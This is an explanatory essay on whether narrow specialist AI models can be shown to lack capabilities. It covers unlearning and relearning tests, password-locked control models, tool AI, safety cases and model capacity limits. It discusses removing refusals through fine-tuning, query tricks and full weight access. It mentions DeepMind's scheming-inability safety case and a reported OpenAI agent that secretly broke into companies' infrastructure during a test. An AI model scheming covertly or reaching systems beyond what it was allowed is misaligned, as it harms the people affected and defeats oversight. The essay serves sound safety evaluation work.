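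Slow recovery can also result from general damage. Before retraining, the FRP model had a general performance score of 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the control, so it may have become worse at learning any task. Training it on an unrelated new task would help test this.

The damage can also be concentrated in the fields that unlearning targets. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights. In a language model with eight billion weights, RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7% on hazardous biology and computer security, 6% on harmless material from the same fields, and 0.2% on general text. Such damage could slow relearning of the hazardous material, but a test of general performance would probably miss it.

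Models with different starting scores are also hard to compare. If one model improves from 30% to 55% and another from 50% to 60%, the first improved more, but the second has the higher final score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving a model after every pass of unlearning, retraining each saved version, and comparing versions that started with nearly the same accuracy. It scores them on questions that were not in the retraining data.

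The unlearning step also has settings that can affect the result. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) tested three unlearning methods at five learning rates. For one method, a score of unlearning quality varied by 0.55 across those rates, but only by 0.03 when an automatic procedure chose the settings. A result such as "RMU hides knowledge" therefore applies to a particular trained model and may not hold for every use of RMU.

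### Choosing the budget and the control

The training budget should be large enough for the control to learn something. If neither model improves, the tester cannot tell how much easier the task is for the specialist. If both reach nearly perfect scores, only their scores from earlier in training can show a difference. It is safest to record each model's whole learning curve and give both the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate. Testers should also choose the target score in advance, so that they cannot pick one that gives the answer they want.

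It also helps to run the same fine-tuning procedure on a model with a known hidden ability. A tester could password-lock a model similar to the specialist and check that the procedure recovers the ability the password unlocks. If it does not, failing to recover the ability from the specialist is only weak evidence that the ability was removed.

When a model is small and trained from scratch, it takes little compute to train a control that was never taught the capability. To test whether Model S has a hidden ability to multiply bare numbers, a tester could train an identical network on the same invoices with the totals left out. If Model S learns to answer questions like "What is 14 times 3.25?" from far fewer examples than the control, it is probably reusing the multiplication it learned for invoices.

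It is much harder to find a control for Model G, because an untrained network is too weak a comparison, as it is for probes. The ideal control would be a general model trained on the same text without any French, but few testers could afford to train one. Language models trained on filtered data are the closest substitute, but they exist for only a few subjects.

For individual facts, the tester doesn't need such a control if the test answers are kept out of the training data, as with Lisbon. For a skill such as translation, an invented language could serve as a rough substitute for the control. If Model G learns to translate French after 20 examples but needs 50,000 for an invented language of similar complexity, it very probably knew French already. The comparison is imperfect because French shares many words with English, so even a model that had never seen French would learn it more easily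 than an invented language without those shared words.

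## Whether narrowness can guarantee that a capability is absent

Testing a specialist for a single hidden ability takes a control, many training runs and a carefully chosen budget, and no developer can repeat that for every ability that might do harm. It would save a great deal of work if a model's narrowness were a guarantee in itself. The argument for that has four premises:

1. The specialist abstains on everything outside its scope.
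2. Nobody who might misuse the specialist can undo the abstention.
3. Nothing inside the scope is dangerous.
4. Specialists do not combine into something with broader abilities.

If all four conditions hold, nobody can obtain the unwanted capability from the specialist. That would satisfy many developers, but it does not show that the capability is absent. Model G, for example, could meet all four and still know the capital of Portugal.

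### AI services and tool AI

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes developing advanced AI as a large collection of services, each for bounded tasks, instead of as one general agent. He expects strong optimisation to keep these services narrow, because unneeded abilities use up memory and compute. He compares them to a bus, which carries many passengers but will never break the land speed record. He concludes that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent".

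This works only if training penalises unused abilities, as it did for the parity networks. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and Model G takes the same compute to run whether or not it knows about Lisbon. Drexler allows for a similar penalty when he suggests that developers choose how heavily to weight computing costs, regardless of what they actually pay. But Michaud and colleagues observe that developers now usually make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model, so most current specialists were not trained with such a penalty.

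Drexler doesn't always want specialist systems to be ignorant, either. He argues that wide knowledge of the world improves a translation system and that the system can still keep to translating. Its safety then depends on how people build and use it, and anyone who can redirect the system can use that knowledge for something else.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues for "tool AI" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This definition doesn't require a tool to be narrow, and his statement to the US Senate for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists narrow AI and controllable general-purpose AI as separate categories. Regulators want a jet engine's failure rate, currently below 0.0001% per hour, and he thinks they should demand similar figures before approving AI with general human-level abilities. Keep The Future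 Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay that also favours tool AI, describes a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests using powerful networks to discover algorithms, then extracting what they have learned into verified code and deploying only that code. This is easy for the arithmetic on an invoice. The calculation takes a few lines, and anyone who reads them can see that they contain no unrelated knowledge, such as facts about Portugal. It is much harder for tasks such as understanding a customer's letter, which people train networks to do largely because nobody has managed to write the program.

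### How reliable the abstention has to be

Suppose a developer wants to show that a specialist answers fewer than one in a million out-of-scope requests, the same figure as for the jet engine. If *n* randomly chosen test requests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The developer therefore needs about 3 million requests without a failure, which is practical for a small model.

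The result holds only for requests like those in the test. Yunis and colleagues' fine-tuned model was much worse at refusing unfamiliar kinds of request, which someone trying to get past a refusal will look for. A figure of one in a million might apply to customers who type the wrong thing by accident, but it would not apply to a determined attacker.

The best reply is to restrict the input instead of relying on the model. A company could replace Model G's text box with a form that accepts only quantities, prices and a tax rate, and returns only a number. Users of the form could not ask about Portugal or read an answer. Drexler recommends controls of this kind at a system's boundaries because they work even when nobody understands the network inside. The form makes the abstention very reliable, but it would do the same for a broad model, and it does not stop anyone who can reach the model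 another way.

### Who can undo the abstention

Developers often present safety evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. An inability case rests on evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control case rests on measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, that are meant to prevent harm even if the model has the capability. Someone with the weights may be able to bypass many of those measures, so a control case also depends on keeping the weights secure.

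The two invoice models support different cases, and the difference depends on the access a person has.

| Access | Model S | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Cannot supply "Lisbon" except by luck. Gives products if someone words the sum as an invoice. | May supply "Lisbon" if a trick gets past the refusal. |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Needs new data that contain the fact. May need little training for bare multiplication. | May supply "Lisbon" after training on other capitals, unless the provider prevents it. |
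| Full weights | Can learn new tasks, within the limits of its size and the available data. | Its refusal can be trained away in private, with as many attempts as the person can afford. |

If users can only query Model G, abstention can be a real barrier. The provider can watch for suspicious requests, limit their number and fix a weakness once someone finds it.

A fine-tuning service gives customers more power, but the provider still controls the weights. It can inspect the training examples and reject any that mention geography. That alone isn't enough, since fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored suppressed biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Testing each customer's finished model is safer because it can catch damage to the refusal behavior, whatever the cause.

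Once people have the full weights, the provider can do none of this. Keep The Future Human warns that users can, and generally do, strip most safeguards from openly released models. The refusal in Model G then only adds to the effort of getting an answer, and the fine-tuning results suggest that this effort is often small.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes two example claims that are relevant here. The first is that a system could cause serious harm but is restricted from doing so, will not be modified to do so, and will not have its weights stolen. A developer could try to defend this claim for Model G. The second is that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. This is too strong even for Model S, because its owner could train it on something else. The paper lists refusal training under the same heading as the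 second claim, as a limit intrinsic to the model. Refusal training does act inside the model, but it is a poor basis for a claim about every possible modification.

### Danger inside the scope

Abstention offers no protection if the permitted task can itself be used for harm. Consider a specialist that scores molecules for toxicity. A chemist uses the scores to discard the most toxic molecules, but a poisoner could use them to select those same molecules. Both uses are within the specialist's scope, so refusing every other task would not stop the poisoner. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay critical of the tool approach, notes that people can misuse even a safe system that cannot act on its own. Drexler agrees that services are neutral in their uses and could give bad actors more power.

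A developer can answer this by choosing a harmless scope, which is convincing for invoice totals but less so for broader scopes. "Answer questions about chemistry" covers both cleaning products and nerve agents, and drawing a finer boundary brings back the problem of recognising unfamiliar requests. Narrowness therefore helps most where the developer can list the permitted inputs and outputs and work out what someone could do with each.

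### When specialists combine

Someone can get an out-of-scope result from Model S without breaking any rule. Model S refuses to say what 100 euros will be worth after three years at 5% interest. A short script could instead send it three ordinary invoice questions:

| Price of one item | Tax | Total from Model S |
|---|---|---|
| 100.00 | 5% | 105.00 |
| 105.00 | 5% | 110.25 |
| 110.25 | 5% | 115.76 |

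The last total is the answer. The script and Model S together computed compound interest, although no single network did. The script could have done the multiplication itself, so Model S added nothing dangerous here, but the same method works with components that are much harder to replace.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that produces a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue, and a third runs code to look for trends. A coordinating agent hands out the tasks and assembles the report. The group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents, and that people might not notice it if they evaluate each agent separately. They suggest tracking which tasks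 groups can solve that their members can't solve alone.

A defender of specialists can argue that much of the breadth in this example comes from the coordinator, which has to plan, delegate and write. If developers keep general coordinators away from their specialists, or limit which specialists can exchange messages, little connects the parts of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central coordinator will always be necessary, because agents might find and hire one another and people might supply the missing skills. Keep The Future Human presents combination as an advantage, because engineers could assemble a broad system from parts that humans can monitor. The safety of a combination therefore depends on its design, and testing the parts separately cannot establish it.

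Facts behave differently from procedures. Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. If no specialist's training data had any connection with Lisbon, linking the specialists together won't produce the name. But the check has to cover all the data jointly. Suppose one specialist has learned that a company's secret alloy has the code name Q7, and another has learned the recipe for Q7 without being told what Q7 is. Neither can give the recipe for the secret alloy, but together they can. In the notation used earlier for a fact *F* and weights *W*,

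I(*W*<sub>1</sub>; *F*) = 0 and I(*W*<sub>2</sub>; *F*) = 0 do not imply I(*W*<sub>1</sub>, *W*<sub>2</sub>; *F*) = 0.

The clearest case is encryption. If one model has memorised a random key and the other has memorised a message encrypted with that key, neither can decrypt the message alone.

### Misuse and loss of control

Removing French from Model G doesn't stop people from using French translation for a harmful purpose if they can download an open general model that translates French. Narrowness protects against misuse only when the specialist model would otherwise offer something hard to get elsewhere, such as knowledge from confidential data or a skill that open models lack.

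Loss of control is a different danger, in which a system causes harm that nobody asked for. Another model's capabilities don't make up for what the system lacks unless the system can call on that model. Michaud and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that many narrow tools might be safer than general systems because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills. In a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Tegmark was concerned about systems that pursue their own goals. The programme had reported that an experimental OpenAI agent secretly broke into several companies' infrastructure during a supposedly controlled test.

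*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a real argument of this kind. Google DeepMind argued that its general model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, because doing so would require both great skill at stealth and enough situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). It used simpler stand-in tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity and pointed out that it avoids the harder problem of proving what a model's aims are.

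The same argument is far stronger for Model S. Its invoices contain nothing about AI developers, safety tests or computer networks, so it has no source for the facts that situational awareness requires. Model G was probably trained on text about all of them. Its refusal makes it less likely to act on that knowledge, but a tester would have to show that no input in ordinary use elicits the knowledge.

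Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes tests for misuse from tests for what a model might do unprompted. To estimate the risk of misuse, testers stand in for people who might modify the model or give it tools, and see how far they get. To estimate what the model might do unprompted, they need a substitute model that behaves at least as badly as the real one could on new inputs. A successful test of the second kind provides little evidence about what someone who stole the weights could do, but it would be unfair to reject the test for that reason.

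Critics doubt that people will be content with narrow tools for long. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems which act for themselves will win on speed and cost. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast tool can only double its overall speed. The essay adds that agents can learn better because they can choose which data to study and how long to spend on a problem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

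Drexler replies that customers want particular services, that no service needs every ability, and that developers can meet broad needs by combining focused components. But he expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and he sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. The critics have a good case against relying on the market to keep AI narrow, especially since the strongest systems in most fields are now general. Their case has little bearing on Model S, because a competitor's selling an agent does not give Model S goals.

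### Model size as a limit

A fixed number of weights can hold only a limited amount of information, and training can't remove that limit, though it can undo a refusal. Drexler includes model size among the controls that developers can use without understanding a network's internal workings.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers can store. They trained them on random sequences of symbols, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could only predict them by memorising them. The researchers could calculate exactly how much information each data set contained and how much of it the trained model saved someone who wanted to write the data down. As the data sets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 10 million weights, that gives

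10,000,000 × 3.6 = 36 million bits = 4.5 million bytes,

or 4.5 megabytes. The estimate doesn't require a great leap from the experiments, because the largest model in their table of capacities had 6.86 million weights and stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a lower estimate for factual knowledge, about 2 bits per weight after a model has seen each fact 1,000 times. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each reduced this to 0.7 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would be 2.5 to 5 megabytes for the same model of 10 million weights. *Physics of Language Models* also estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits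 of knowledge. At 2 bits per weight, the 10-million-weight model could hold about a seven-hundredth of that amount, whatever its training data.

These figures describe what particular training methods achieved, so they are not strict limits. A weight stored in 16 bits could in principle carry 16 bits of information, so the strict limit for 10 million weights is 20 megabytes, more than four times the estimate from Morris and colleagues.

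A model's small size can rule out that it stores an encyclopedia, but not that it stores a single dangerous recipe. Identifying one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a list of 200 capitals needs roughly 2,700 bits, less than 0.01% of a 4.5-megabyte capacity. Ten pages of instructions take up about 30 kilobytes as plain text, so 150 such documents would fit.

The estimate also leaves out skills. Morris and colleagues deliberately excluded generalisation, and a model that has learned to multiply can produce far more products than it could memorise. The limit also does not apply to facts that a search tool supplies while the model is working. Someone who has the weights can add more, although adding a billion weights to a model with 10 million mostly amounts to building a new model.

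A model's small size is a better reason to rule out loss of control than to rule out misuse. A system that acts independently in many situations probably needs broad knowledge, which a small model has less room to store, while a person with a harmful purpose may need only one fact or procedure.

### What a defensible claim has to state

The claim "This model is narrow, so it is safe" can't be checked. A developer can defend a more limited claim by naming the task, the access, the budget, the control and the remaining uncertainty. The figures in these two examples are invented.

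| | Claim about Model S | Claim about Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating short French sentences with a score of at least 60% | Naming capital cities |
| Access | Full weights | Queries only |
| Budget | 10,000 translated sentences | 3 million requests, including known tricks |
| Control | An untrained network of the same design needs 50,000 sentences; Model S needs 48,000 | The same model without refusal training names 98% of capitals |
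| Result | Model S stays below 60% within the budget | Model G names no capitals |
| Remaining uncertainty | A better training method might need fewer sentences | A new trick might work, and the claim lapses if the weights leak |

The claim about Model S is that the ability is absent, since the model needs nearly as much French to learn the language as an untrained network does. For Model G, the claim is only that users can't reach the ability through queries. Its control shows that the questions bring out the answers when nothing blocks them, so the model clearly has the ability. This weaker claim may be enough for a business that only lets customers query its model.

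Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as an attempt to find an upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. Testers choose the measure, construct a similar but safer task, get the model to perform as well as they can on it, and extrapolate to the real risk. They have to justify that extrapolation separately. For example, a model's failure to translate short sentences is good evidence that it can't translate long ones, but poor evidence that it can't write French computer manuals with a dictionary in the prompt.

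The testing budget should match the resources of the people the developer is worried about. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for lone terrorists, because they have more labour and probably more skill, but not for every machine-learning researcher in the world. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, testers can repeat the evaluation when better methods appear, and the developer can withdraw the model if necessary. After a public release nobody can withdraw it, so the developer has to forecast how cheap retraining will become.

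Fine-tuning limits the model's possible performance only if the training penalises poor performance and corrects it. Redwood Research gives several reasons why it might not. There may be too few demonstrations, or people may demonstrate a worse method than the model could use. In one test of research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to copy humans might hold them back. A model might also pick up an ability during a long task in a way that ordinary training would not reproduce. These problems are less serious for a small invoice model than for a powerful agent, but a developer should say which of them the tests ruled out.

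Trials on models with known hidden abilities can quantify some of this uncertainty. If testers hide an ability in 20 models similar to the specialist and their procedure recovers it every time, they can be 95% confident that the procedure misses fewer than about 14% of abilities hidden in that way. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million such models without a miss, and the result would still not cover abilities hidden in other ways.
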